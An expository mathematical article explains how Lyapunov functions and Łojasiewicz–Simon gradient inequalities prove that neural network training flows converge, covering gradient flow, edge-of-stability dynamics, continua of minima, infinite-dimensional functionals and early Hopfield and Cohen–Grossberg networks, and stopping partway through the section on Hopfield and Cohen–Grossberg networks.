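# Łojasiewicz inequalities and Lyapunov functions as proofs that neural network training converges, including training rules that are not gradient descent

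## What it means for training to settle at a point

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training data. A convergence theorem describes where the weights end up if the steps go on forever. Many such theorems replace the steps with a differential equation. They then combine a Lyapunov function, which never increases during training, with a Łojasiewicz inequality, which gives a lower bound on a function's steepness near its flat points.

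### From small steps to a flow

Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, updates the weights u by

u_{k+1} = u_k − η∇L(u_k),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η the learning rate, or step size. Other rules put a different vector F(u) in the place of ∇L(u). Dividing by η gives (u_{k+1} − u_k)/η = −F(u_k). If one step counts as a time η, the left side becomes a derivative as η shrinks to zero:

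u' = −F(u).

This equation is the flow of the learning rule, and F is its vector field. When F = ∇L it is the gradient flow.

Gradient descent is the forward Euler method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving differential equations, applied to the gradient flow, so numerical analysis provides bounds on the gap between the two. For least-squares regression on n data points, with data matrix X and targets y, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) bounds the gap over K steps of size ε by (ε‖Xᵀy‖/2n)(exp(Kεs) − 1), where s is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. Over a fixed time Kε, this bound is proportional to the step size. But it grows exponentially with that time, so it can't be used to prove convergence as t → ∞.

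For deep networks, gradient descent often follows gradient flow more closely than such bounds suggest. Experiments in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) show that, in basic settings, reducing the step size often changes the trajectory only slightly. The agreement fails when the step size η is too large for the curvature of the loss. For the one-variable loss L(u) = ½Su², gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − ηS at every step. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the iterates flip sign and grow, while the gradient flow u' = −Su decays to zero. In a network, S corresponds to the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss).

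Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained a Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with learning rate η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900. From then on, gradient descent oscillated without diverging and left the path of the gradient flow. Their central flow instead follows the time-averaged weights. When a single Hessian eigenvalue equals 2/η, the central flow is the gradient flow with the component along the gradient of the sharpness removed. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses three coupled equations for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The size grows or shrinks at the rate S − 2/η, where S is the sharpness, and if it starts at zero the model reduces to the gradient flow. Training at ordinary learning rates may therefore still resemble a flow, but a theorem about the gradient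 flow of L describes it only while the sharpness stays below 2/η.

### Equilibria and Lyapunov functions

An equilibrium is a point where F(u) = 0, so a flow that starts there stays there. A critical point is a point where ∇L(u) = 0. These are the same points for the gradient flow, but they can differ for other rules. For example, the central flow is at equilibrium wherever ∇L is parallel to the gradient of the sharpness, even if ∇L is not zero.

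A Lyapunov function is a continuous function E whose value E(u(t)) never increases along the flow u' = −F(u). If E is differentiable, the chain rule gives dE/dt = −⟨∇E(u), F(u)⟩, so E is a Lyapunov function when ⟨∇E(u), F(u)⟩ ≥ 0 for all u. (Many texts, including Ohio State University's *LaSalle’s Invariance Principle* (2025), write the flow as x' = F(x), which reverses the inequality.) For the gradient flow, the loss L is itself a Lyapunov function, because dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ 0.

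A Lyapunov function is strict if it stays constant only on trajectories that are equilibria, and a flow with a strict Lyapunov function is called gradient-like. *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* (Haraux and Jendoubi, 2018) gives the example u'' + u' + u³ − u = 0, which describes a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Its energy ½u'² + ¼u⁴ − ½u² falls at the rate u'². This rate is zero for an instant when the ball turns round, but the energy stays constant only if the ball stays at rest, so the energy is strict. Without the friction term u', the energy is constant on every trajectory, so it is still a Lyapunov function but not a strict one.

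### Four claims about the end of training

Saying that training has converged can mean that the weights stay bounded, that the loss approaches a limit, that the gradient tends to zero, or that the weights approach a single point, which is called point convergence. For a gradient flow with a smooth loss, point convergence implies the other three, because the limit of a convergent trajectory is always an equilibrium. None of the other three implies point convergence.

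The gradient flow for the loss L(u) = e^(−u) has the solution u(t) = log t. Along it, the loss and the size of the gradient both equal 1/t and tend to zero, while the weight u grows without bound. Classifiers can behave in a similar way. Their usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the correct label and reaches zero only in the limit of infinite confidence. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024), the low-loss regions for cross-entropy extend outwards from the origin, and the weights drift slowly away from it. Real training may therefore violate a theorem's assumption that the weights stay bounded. One remedy is to add a multiple of ‖u‖² to the loss, a practice close to weight decay. The gradient flow of a non-negative loss with this penalty cannot escape to infinity, because the penalised loss would have to rise.

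Boundedness does not guarantee convergence either. The function sin(log t) stays between −1 and 1 and its derivative tends to zero, but it swings back and forth forever, with each swing taking about 23 times as long as the one before. A flow on a line cannot produce this motion. A moving trajectory never crosses an equilibrium, so a bounded one goes in a single direction and converges. In the plane, a trajectory can go around an equilibrium. Haraux and Jendoubi recount that Haskell Curry conjectured, and Jacob Palis and Welington de Melo proved, that a bounded gradient flow may fail to converge even when the loss has derivatives of every order. In such a case the first three claims hold and the fourth fails.

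For a bounded gradient flow, the second and third claims hold together. Integrating dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² shows that the integral of ‖∇L‖² over all time is finite. On a bounded region of a smooth loss, ‖∇L‖² cannot change arbitrarily fast, so it must tend to zero.

When training takes finite, noisy steps, the loss can level off without the gradient approaching zero. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on the ImageNet dataset. In each period of constant step size, the training loss levelled off while the gradient norm stayed roughly the same. A run of 300 epochs (passes through the data) at learning rate 0.01 made no clear progress after about 50, and its gradient did not shrink. They saw the same with the language model Transformer-XL, although on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset the gradient norm could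 reach zero.

Their two-variable example is gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, where the classical theory guarantees convergence for steps below 0.02. With step 0.01 the iterates settle at a point. With step 0.04 they jump among a few points, and only the time averages of the loss and gradient norm converge. The usual training curve also looks smoother because it is an average. On ImageNet, the moving average of the loss over an epoch was much smoother than the loss of the weights at the end of each epoch. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the weights have stopped moving. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, had already argued from training paths that the weights can move a long way through flat regions while the loss appears to have converged.

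### LaSalle's invariance principle

The limit set of a trajectory is the set of points that the trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to as time goes to infinity. The trajectory log t has an empty limit set. If a trajectory is bounded, its limit set is non-empty, closed, bounded and connected (all in one piece), and the distance between the trajectory and the set tends to zero. The limit set is also invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

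LaSalle's invariance principle, which the American mathematician Joseph LaSalle developed in exchange with Evgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii in the Soviet Union, shows that a bounded trajectory with a strict Lyapunov function E approaches the set of equilibria. E decreases along the trajectory and is bounded below, so it has a limit c. By continuity, E equals c at every point of the limit set. A second trajectory started at any point of the limit set stays in the set by invariance, so E is constant along it. Because E is strict, that starting point is an equilibrium. The limit set therefore contains only equilibria, all at level c, and the original trajectory approaches it because it is bounded.

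If the equilibria at level c are isolated, the solution converges to one of them, because a closed and bounded set of isolated points is finite, and a finite connected set is a single point. The rolling ball's only equilibria are at rest at −1, 0 and 1, so every solution converges to one of these three.

If the stationary points are not isolated, the argument shows only that the weights approach the set of stationary points, not that they converge to one of them. For example, *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (2019) studies a method that stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately. It proves that either the loss tends to zero or the weights approach a set of stationary points, and states that convergence to a specific point remains unproved. Assuming more smoothness or using the Lyapunov function more cleverly would not generally be enough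 to prove convergence to a single point. Fokin's *On limit sets of trajectories of dynamical systems of gradient type* (1981) proves that any set of stationary points that can be a limit set for a general flow can also be one for a gradient flow.

### Why networks have continua of equilibria

If a network with two weights, a and b, maps x to abx and is trained to output 1 for the input 1, its loss (ab − 1)² is zero on the whole hyperbola ab = 1. Every point on this curve is an equilibrium of the gradient flow, and none is isolated.

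*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) shows that this is typical when a network has more weights than data points. Suppose a smooth network with n weights and one output is trained on d data points with squared loss. The d errors define a map H from n-dimensional to d-dimensional space. The loss is |H|², so zero loss means H = 0, which is d equations in n unknowns. By Sard's theorem, a standard result on smooth maps, an arbitrarily small change to the training labels can make these equations independent at every solution. The solutions, if any exist, then form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. Cooper proves that solutions exist for suitable smooth activation functions when the last hidden layer has at least d units. With b outputs, the dimension becomes n − bd, as in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020).

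Isolated minima occur, but making the network slightly wider removes them. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a one-layer network trained to match a target network of k neurons. If the trained network also has exactly k neurons, it has k! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the neurons, but with more neurons it has infinitely many global minima. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) extends this to deeper networks. If the smallest network that reaches zero loss has a unique solution up to reordering of its neurons, adding one neuron per layer is enough to join the separate minima into a single connected set.

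Cooper's count gives no surface when there are more data points than weights, as there are for many large language models. Symmetries can still produce continua of critical points in that case. In the two-weight network, multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The same rescaling works for the query and key matrices of a plain attention layer, because they affect the output only through their product. If these matrices are non-zero at a critical point, rescaling them gives a continuum of critical points. LaSalle's principle then doesn't determine whether the weights stop or keep drifting along the continuum. A Łojasiewicz inequality proves that they stop, because it makes the length of their path finite.

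### When a vector field is a gradient

A smooth vector field F on the whole space is the gradient of some function exactly when its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂F_i/∂u_j, is symmetric at every point. Symmetry is necessary because the order of differentiation doesn't change a mixed second derivative. It is sufficient because, when it holds, the function f(u) = ∫₀¹⟨F(su), u⟩ds has gradient F.

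Let J be the quarter turn of the plane, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and let F(u) = u + aJu. The Jacobian of F has rows (1, −a) and (a, 1), which is symmetric only if a = 0. For any other a, the flow u' = −F(u) is not the gradient flow of any function, but it still has a strict Lyapunov function, E = ½‖u‖². Since Ju is perpendicular to u, the rotation term does not affect E, and dE/dt = −‖u‖². Trajectories spiral into the origin, with radius shrinking like e^(−t) and the angle turning at the constant rate a. If F were aJu alone, with a nonzero, they would circle the origin forever. The cosine of the angle between F and ∇E is 1/√(1 + a²) everywhere away from the origin. The angle condition requires a positive lower bound on this cosine. Under that condition, Lageman's *Pointwise convergence of gradient-like systems* extended Łojasiewicz's convergence theorem beyond gradient flows.

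A rule can also fail the test only because of the choice of coordinates. If each weight has its own fixed learning rate, then F = P∇L, where P is the diagonal matrix of these positive rates, and the Jacobian of F is usually not symmetric. The loss still decreases, and in the rescaled weights P^(−1/2)u the rule is an ordinary gradient flow.

Several important learning rules are not plain gradient flows in the weights:

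- Momentum methods give the weights a velocity v, with u' = v and v' = −v − ∇L(u) in the simplest case.
- Temporal-difference learning, a method of reinforcement learning, moves a prediction of future reward towards a target that includes the learner's own next prediction.
- In differentiable games, each player descends its own loss, which depends on the other players' weights as well.
- Networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, have losses with kinks, where a set of generalised gradients replaces the gradient.
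- Feedback alignment sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own.
- Adam divides a running average of the gradient, coordinate by coordinate, by a running estimate of its typical size.
- Lion uses only the signs of an averaged gradient.
- Muon replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix by an approximately orthogonal matrix.
- In the limit of infinite width, a probability distribution over neurons takes the place of the weight vector, and the flow moves that distribution.

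## Łojasiewicz's inequality and Simon's extension, 1963–1983

Haraux and Jendoubi extend the example of Palis and de Melo and give an explicit formula for a smooth loss with a bounded gradient flow that never settles at a point. In polar coordinates (r, φ), its simplest case is

L = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − A(r) sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))] for r < 1, where A(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴),

and L = 0 for r ≥ 1. The loss is positive inside the unit circle and zero everywhere else. One trajectory of the gradient flow follows the spiral φ = 1/(1−r²), which winds outwards towards the circle without reaching it. The sine is zero along this spiral, so the loss there is simply e^(−φ), and every turn divides it by e^(2π), or about 535.

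Near the circle, the gradient on the spiral has almost the same size as the loss. The angle φ therefore grows at a rate of about e^(−φ), so φ is roughly log t and each turn takes about 535 times as long as the one before. The loss and the gradient both tend to zero like 1/t, but the weights keep circling, and their limit set is the whole unit circle. The angle grows like log t, as u does under the loss e^(−u), but the weights stay bounded because the path winds around a circle.

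The function L has derivatives of every order near the circle, but it is not analytic there. A function is analytic if its Taylor series at each point adds up to the function itself nearby. As r approaches 1, the factor e^(−1/(1−r²)) tends to zero faster than any power of 1 − r. Every derivative of L is therefore zero on the circle, and so is the Taylor series, yet L is positive just inside. (The formula is less smooth at the origin, but one can change it there without touching the outer part of the spiral.)

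Haraux and Jendoubi's full formula contains an integer k, which is 1 in the version above. They conjecture that larger values of k bring the function closer to analytic, as measured by how fast its derivatives grow with their order. If they are right, no condition of this type weaker than analyticity can guarantee convergence.

### The inequality for analytic functions

An analytic loss cannot have a bounded gradient flow that circles forever. This follows from an inequality that the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz published in 1963. If f is analytic near a critical point a, there are positive numbers c and σ and an exponent θ, with 0 < θ ≤ 1/2, such that

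‖∇f(u)‖ ≥ c|f(u) − f(a)|^(1−θ) whenever ‖u − a‖ < σ.

Near a, the gradient can be small only where f is very close to f(a), so f equals f(a) at every critical point within distance σ of a. On the spiral, ‖∇L‖ is about equal to L, so the inequality would require L^θ to stay above a positive constant. L tends to zero, so the inequality fails for every positive θ.

If the inequality holds for some θ, it also holds for any smaller θ, perhaps on a smaller ball, so the interesting exponent is the largest θ that works. Many papers use a single letter for the whole power 1 − θ, so their exponents lie between 1/2 and 1.

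For a function of one variable, the exponent is θ = 1/k if the first non-zero term in the Taylor series of f(x) − f(a) is a multiple of (x − a)^k. Now let f be a monomial in several variables x_i, with positive integer powers n_i that add up to N. Suppose every |x_i| is at most 1, and let m be the smallest of them. Then |f| ≥ m^N, so m ≤ |f|^(1/N). The derivative of f with respect to the coordinate of smallest size has size n_i|f|/m, which is at least |f|^(1−1/N), so the inequality holds with θ = 1/N.

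*Resolution of singularities and geometric proofs of the Łojasiewicz inequalities* reduces the general case to monomials. Resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, gives a change of variables u = π(x) that makes f(π(x)) − f(a) locally a monomial, up to sign. By the chain rule, the norm of the gradient of f(π(x)) is at most a constant times the norm of the gradient of f, so the lower bound on the gradient carries over to f. Łojasiewicz's own proof instead used the geometry of semianalytic sets, which are defined by analytic equations and inequalities.

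The inequality does not require critical points to be isolated. In the two-weight network with loss L = (ab − 1)², the gradient is 2(ab − 1)(b, a), so ‖∇L‖ = 2√(a² + b²)·√L. Near the hyperbola ab = 1, a² + b² is at least about 2, so θ = 1/2 works all along this curve of minima. The same calculation applies to the surfaces of minima that Cooper found in wide networks. For these networks, L = ‖H‖², where H is the vector of errors, and ∇L = 2DHᵀH, where DH is the matrix of partial derivatives of H. If the smallest singular value of DH is at least s > 0 near a minimum, then ‖∇L‖ ≥ 2s√L, so θ = 1/2 works there too.

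A network built from analytic parts, such as tanh or GELU units and softmax attention, has an analytic loss under squared error or cross-entropy. ReLU units are not analytic, so networks that use them need the extension of Łojasiewicz's inequality to tame functions, which began with Kurdyka's *On gradients of functions definable in o-minimal structures* (1998).

### Why the path has finite length

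Let u(t) be a bounded solution of u' = −∇f(u), with f analytic. The value f(u(t)) decreases to a limit, and subtracting a constant from f makes this limit zero. If f(u(t)) reaches zero, it cannot fall further, so u(t) is constant from then on. Otherwise f(u(t)) stays positive.

Every point of the limit set is an equilibrium with f = 0, and the inequality holds in some ball around it, with its own c and θ. The limit set is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these balls cover it. The smallest c and the smallest θ among them then work in all the balls, as long as |f| ≤ 1. From some time T onwards, the trajectory stays inside the balls and f(u(t)) stays below 1. The chain rule then gives

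−d/dt f(u)^θ = θf(u)^(θ−1)‖∇f(u)‖² = θf(u)^(θ−1)‖∇f(u)‖·‖u'‖ ≥ cθ‖u'‖.

The second equality holds because ‖u'‖ = ‖∇f(u)‖, and the last step is Łojasiewicz's inequality. So f^θ falls by at least cθ for every unit of distance that the weights travel. Since f^θ cannot become negative, integrating from t to infinity gives

length of the path after time t ≤ f(u(t))^θ/(cθ).

If the inequality holds along the whole path from the starting point u₀, the path's total length is at most f(u₀)^θ/(cθ). The distance between u(s) and u(t) is at most the length of the path between them, and that length tends to zero as s and t grow, so the weights converge to a single point. This is Łojasiewicz's theorem that every bounded gradient flow of an analytic function converges. The function only has to be analytic in a ball that contains the trajectory.

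The length bound also limits how far a point with low loss can be from a zero of f. If f is never negative and the flow from u ends at a zero of f without leaving the region where the inequality holds, some zero of f lies within f(u)^θ/(cθ) of u. Łojasiewicz had proved a distance inequality of this kind in 1959, while working on the problem of dividing distributions, a kind of generalised function, by ordinary functions. He recounts in a later survey that Laurent Schwartz had posed the problem for analytic functions, and that the answer is plainly negative for functions that are merely smooth.

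A trajectory of finite length can still wind around its limit infinitely often, in ever smaller turns. When a ≠ 0, F(u) = u + aJu is not a gradient, and the trajectories of its flow wind in this way. René Thom conjectured that for gradient flows of analytic functions, the direction from the limit point to the moving point also converges, which would rule out such winding. Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved the conjecture in 2000.

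Convexity gives convergence without a Łojasiewicz inequality. If f is convex and has a minimum, the distance from u(t) to each minimum never increases. The trajectory is therefore bounded, and its limit set contains a minimum. Since the distance to this minimum cannot increase, the trajectory converges to it. This argument is of little use for neural networks, because even (ab − 1)² is not convex.

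### How fast the weights converge

Write z(t) for f(u(t)), still with limit zero. The inequality gives

z' = −‖∇f(u)‖² ≤ −c²z^(2−2θ).

If θ = 1/2, the right side is −c²z, so z decays at least as fast as e^(−c²t). The distance to the limit is at most 2√z/c, so it decays at least as fast as e^(−c²t/2). If θ < 1/2, dividing by z^(2−2θ) and integrating shows that z^(2θ−1) grows at least linearly with time, so z is at most a constant times t^(−1/(1−2θ)). The length bound is proportional to z^θ, so the distance to the limit is at most a constant times t^(−θ/(1−2θ)).

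For f(x) = x², |f′(x)| = 2|x| = 2f^(1/2), so θ = 1/2 and c = 2. The predicted rate e^(−2t) matches the exact solution x(t) = x(0)e^(−2t). For f(x) = x⁴, |f′(x)| = 4|x|³ = 4f^(3/4), so θ = 1/4 and c = 4. The predicted rate t^(−1/2) matches the decay of the exact solution x(t) = x(0)/√(1 + 8x(0)²t). In both examples, the length bound f(x(0))^θ/(cθ) equals |x(0)|, the distance the flow covers. Halving the distance to the minimum always takes the same time for x², but for x⁴ it eventually requires quadrupling the total running time.

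Training can be slow even when the exponent is 1/2. For f(x) = εx², θ is 1/2 for every positive ε, but c = 2√ε and the distance to the minimum decays like e^(−2εt), which is arbitrarily slow for small enough ε.

Also in 1963, the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak used the case θ = 1/2 in a global form, now known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality: ‖∇f(u)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(u) − f*) for all u, where f* is the minimum value and μ > 0. The gap f − f* then decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt) from any starting point. The trajectory has length at most √(2(f(u₀) − f*)/μ), so we don't need to assume it is bounded. The condition is much stronger than analyticity because it makes every critical point a global minimum. The loss (ab − 1)² violates it at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1.

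Analyticity guarantees a positive exponent, but the exponent may be tiny. Kurdyka (2022), in *Gradient inequalities, generalizations and quantitative aspects*, describes how to find it from the talweg, or valley line. On each level set of f near the critical point, choose a point where the gradient is smallest or nearly so. These points can be chosen to form a curve. If f changes like s^k along it, where s is the distance from the critical point, then θ = 1/k works. For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, counting the solutions of the equations for this curve gives

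θ ≥ 1/(d(3d − 4)^(n−1)).

For the two-weight network, with d = 4 and n = 2, this bound is only 1/32, although the inequality holds with θ = 1/2 on the whole curve of minima. For a polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables, the bound is 1/536,870,912. Janusz Gwoździewicz proved a better bound for strict local minima and maxima, 1/((d − 1)ⁿ + 1), which is 1/59,050 in the same case. That exponent still guarantees only a decay of t^(−1/59,048). Such bounds prove that the weights converge but give no useful estimate of how long they take.

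The lengths of the paths show a similar growth with dimension. Inside a ball of radius r, any gradient path of a polynomial of degree d in n ≥ 2 variables has length at most

rν(n)[(3d − 4)^(n−1) + 2(3d − 3)^(n−2)], where ν(n) ≤ 2n.

This bound does not depend on the polynomial's coefficients, but it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Any bound that holds for all polynomials must grow exponentially, because examples built from Chebyshev polynomials show that quartic polynomials can have paths in the unit ball of length at least about 2ⁿ. A network's loss may behave far better than these examples, but analyticity alone is not enough to prove it.

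### Stable equilibria and local minima

Łojasiewicz's theorem does not determine what kind of critical point the flow reaches. In the two-weight network, a flow that starts on the line a = −b stays on it and converges to the saddle at the origin. Almost any small disturbance moves the weights off this line, and the flow then turns away towards the hyperbola. An equilibrium is stable if, for any chosen distance, every trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays within that distance of it, so the saddle is not stable.

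Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, proved that for analytic functions the stable equilibria of the gradient flow are exactly the local minima. Suppose a is a local minimum with f(a) = 0. In any small enough ball around a, of radius ε, f ≥ 0 and Łojasiewicz's inequality holds. If a trajectory starts within ε/2 of a, and close enough that the length bound f^θ/(cθ) is less than ε/2, it is too short to leave the ball, so a is stable.

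If a is not a local minimum, f < 0 at some points arbitrarily close to it. A trajectory that started at one of these points and stayed in a small ball around a would approach critical points in that ball. By Łojasiewicz's inequality, f is zero at all of those critical points. But f starts below zero and never increases along the flow, so the trajectory must leave the ball.

Smooth functions can violate the equivalence in both directions. The function f(x) = e^(−1/x²) sin(1/x), with f(0) = 0, takes negative values arbitrarily close to 0, so 0 is not a local minimum. But local minima accumulate at 0 from both sides and trap nearby trajectories, which makes 0 stable. For a minimum that is not stable, Absil and Kurdyka use

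f(x, y) = e^(−1/y²)(y² + 1 + sin(1/y²))/(1 + x²),

with f = 0 on the line y = 0. This function is positive off the line, so the origin is a minimum. The sine creates infinitely many barriers that a falling y cannot pass. A trajectory that starts near the origin with x and y positive remains above one of them, where f still decreases as x grows, and x tends to infinity.

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and nearby trajectories also converge to it. Absil and Kurdyka show that for an analytic function f, the asymptotically stable equilibria are exactly the strict local minima, where f is larger at every other nearby point. The minima on the hyperbola ab = 1 are stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push along the curve leaves the weights at a different minimum. Training that converges to a point in a continuum of minima therefore may not return to that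 point after a disturbance.

These results also hold for u' = −Q(u)∇f(u), where Q(u) is a symmetric positive-definite matrix that varies smoothly with u. This includes gradient flow with a separate fixed learning rate for each weight.

### Simon's inequality for functionals

In many flows of physics and geometry, the thing that changes is a whole function, not a finite list of numbers. A functional assigns a number, such as an energy, to each function. For example, the energy

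E(u) = ∫ (½|∇u|² + ¼u⁴ − ½u²) dx

has the gradient flow u_t = Δu + u − u³, a heat equation with an extra term that pushes the value at each point towards −1 or 1. Here u_t is the time derivative, and the Laplacian Δu smooths out differences between neighbouring points.

T. I. Zelenyak had used a Lyapunov function in 1968 to prove that bounded solutions of such equations converge in one space dimension. Hiroshi Matano obtained a similar result ten years later by following the points where a solution is zero. Galaktionov, Pohozaev and Shishkov note in *On convergence in smooth gradient systems with branching of equilibria* (2018) that Matano's method cannot extend to higher dimensions.

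Leon Simon's *Asymptotics for a class of non-linear evolution equations* (1983) extended Łojasiewicz's method to functionals without this restriction. It treats energies of functions on a compact manifold, where the energy density depends analytically on the function and its gradient. The evolution equation may include an outside force that decays exponentially. If a solution starts close enough to an equilibrium, either its energy eventually falls below that of the equilibrium or it converges to an equilibrium.

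Simon also treated equations with a second time derivative and friction, and applied them to minimal surfaces. Near a singular point, such a surface can look more and more like a cone under increasing magnification, but the cone it resembles might keep changing. Simon treated the logarithm of the magnification as time and proved that the surface approaches a single cone, provided that one of the possible cones has multiplicity one and no singularity except at its tip. More than 250 articles had cited Simon's ideas by 2014, according to Feehan's *Global Existence and Convergence of Solutions to Gradient Systems* (2014).

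### Why analyticity is not enough in infinite dimensions

Let u = (u₁, u₂, …) be a sequence of numbers with finite sum of squares, and let

E(u) = Σ λₙuₙ²,

where the λₙ are positive and tend to zero. This functional is a quadratic polynomial, so it is analytic, and its only critical point is 0. If only the n-th coordinate is non-zero and it equals s > 0, then E = λₙs² and ‖∇E‖ = 2λₙs. For any θ > 0,

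‖∇E‖/E^(1−θ) = 2λₙ^θ s^(2θ−1).

With s fixed, this ratio tends to zero as n grows, so no positive c bounds it from below, however small s is. The inequality therefore fails for every exponent on every ball around 0. If the sum stopped after N terms, with the λₙ in decreasing order, the inequality would hold with θ = 1/2 and c = 2√λ_N, which tends to zero as N increases.

The flow of E still converges to 0, with each coordinate equal to uₙ(0)e^(−2λₙt), but its path can be infinitely long. For example, if λₙ = 2^(−n) and uₙ(0) = 1/n, the n-th coordinate alone moves a distance of (e^(−2) − e^(−4))/n, or about 0.12/n, between times 2ⁿ and 2^(n+1). These time intervals do not overlap, so the path is at least as long as the sum of these distances, which is infinite. The failure of the inequality therefore rules out the finite-length proof but not convergence. A related difficulty arises for infinitely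 wide networks.

Haraux and Jendoubi consider a quadratic functional E(u) = ½⟨Au, u⟩ with A bounded and symmetric. They show that the inequality holds at 0 for some positive θ if and only if the non-zero points of the spectrum of A (a generalisation of its set of eigenvalues) do not accumulate at zero. In that case θ = 1/2 works.

Beyond quadratic functionals, this condition on the second derivative is not sufficient. Their counterexample is the sum of |u_k|^(2k+2)/(2k+2)! over k ≥ 2. Its second derivative at 0 is zero, so the spectrum is a single point and has no accumulation point. Along the k-th axis, the functional is proportional to |u_k|^(2k+2), so θ can be at most 1/(2k+2). These bounds tend to 0 as k grows, so no positive θ satisfies them all.

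The usual remedy is to require that A, the second derivative of E at the critical point, have a finite-dimensional kernel (the space of vectors v with Av = 0) and a closed range. A closed range means that ‖Av‖ is at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖v‖ for all v in a complement of the kernel. The operators that arise from the Laplacian on a bounded region satisfy both conditions, because their eigenvalues tend to infinity in absolute value instead of accumulating at zero, and each eigenvalue has only finitely many independent eigenfunctions.

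If E and its derivative are also analytic on suitable spaces, Haraux and Jendoubi prove the inequality by reducing it to Łojasiewicz's. Take the critical point to be 0 with E(0) = 0, and let m be the dimension of the kernel. For each small vector ξ in the kernel, the inverse function theorem gives a point Ψ(ξ) where the derivative of E lies in the kernel. The function Γ(ξ) = E(Ψ(ξ)) is then an analytic function of m real variables, so Łojasiewicz's inequality applies to it with some exponent θ.

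Now let ξ be the projection of u onto the kernel, and write DE for the derivative of E. Haraux and Jendoubi show that, near 0,

‖∇Γ(ξ)‖ ≤ C‖DE(u)‖ and |E(u) − Γ(ξ)| ≤ K‖DE(u)‖².

Together with the inequality for Γ, these bounds give

|E(u)|^(1−θ) ≤ C′‖DE(u)‖ + K′‖DE(u)‖^(2−2θ).

Since 2 − 2θ ≥ 1, the second term is also at most a constant times ‖DE(u)‖ near 0, which proves the inequality for E. If the critical points near 0 form a smooth surface of the same dimension m as the kernel, Γ is constant. The bound on E − Γ then gives θ = 1/2, even without analyticity.

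For the convergence proof, Haraux and Jendoubi also assume that the trajectory stays in a compact set, because a bounded trajectory in an infinite-dimensional space can have an empty limit set. The finite-length argument and the rates then carry over.

### Later versions

Ralph Chill's *On the Łojasiewicz–Simon gradient inequality* (2003) proves a version of the inequality for functionals that need not be analytic. One application is the equation u_t − Δu + |u|^(p−1)u + λu = 0, whose energy satisfies the inequality near 0 with θ = 1/(p + 1), the same exponent as for the function |x|^(p+1) of one real variable. For p = 3, θ is 1/4 and the distance bound is again t^(−1/2).

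A later abstract version by Haraux and Jendoubi assumes that the second derivative has a finite-dimensional kernel and a positive lower bound in the remaining directions, but it requires a Hilbert space. Feehan and Maridakis (2015), in *Łojasiewicz–Simon gradient inequalities for analytic and Morse–Bott functions on Banach spaces*, removed that requirement. They measure the function and its gradient in different norms, because a norm in which the second derivative behaves well may be too weak to make the energy analytic. They note that some inequalities for mean curvature flow, which moves a surface in proportion to its curvature, still do not appear to follow from any abstract theorem.

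For the heat equation u_t = Δu + f(u) with zero boundary values, Galaktionov and colleagues assume only that f has a continuous derivative. They prove that bounded solutions converge exponentially if, near every non-isolated equilibrium, the equilibria form a smooth surface with the same dimension as the kernel. They also show that for some infinitely differentiable f, no Łojasiewicz–Simon inequality holds with a positive exponent. If the surface of equilibria has a smaller dimension than the kernel, bounded solutions can fail to converge. Adapting the Palis–de Melo construction gives examples for heat equations whose smooth source term also depends on position.

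## Early neural network models, 1982–2007

Lyapunov functions entered neural network theory mainly through networks with fixed weights. In a recurrent network, units feed signals back to one another, and the activity x_i of each unit i changes over time. John Hopfield proposed in 1982 that such a network could act as a memory. The stored patterns are equilibria of the activity, and a network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern settles at the original.

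*Convergent Activation Dynamics in Continuous Time Networks* (Hirsch, 1989) distinguishes activation dynamics, in which the network's activity changes, from weight dynamics, in which the network learns by changing its weights. It adds a third, "little explored" possibility, in which both change at once. The same mathematics applies to all three, but the network has produced an answer when its activity converges and has stopped learning when its weights converge.

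### The energy of a symmetric network

Cohen and Grossberg (1983), in *Absolute stability of global pattern formation and parallel memory storage*, studied networks of the form

x_i' = a_i(x_i)[b_i(x_i) − Σ_k c_ik d_k(x_k)].

Here d_k(x_k) is the output of unit k, which never decreases as its activity rises, and c_ik is the strength with which unit k inhibits unit i. A negative c_ik means excitation. The function b_i describes how the unit would behave alone, and a_i > 0 is an amplification factor. Hopfield's continuous network of 1984,

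x_i' = −δ_i x_i + Σ_k w_ik g_k(x_k) + I_i,

is the case with a_i = 1, b_i(x_i) = I_i − δ_i x_i and c_ik = −w_ik, where δ_i > 0 is a decay rate and I_i a constant input.

Suppose the connections are symmetric, so that c_ik = c_ki, and let

V(x) = −Σ_i ∫₀^(x_i) b_i(s)d_i'(s)ds + ½Σ_(j,k) c_jk d_j(x_j)d_k(x_k).

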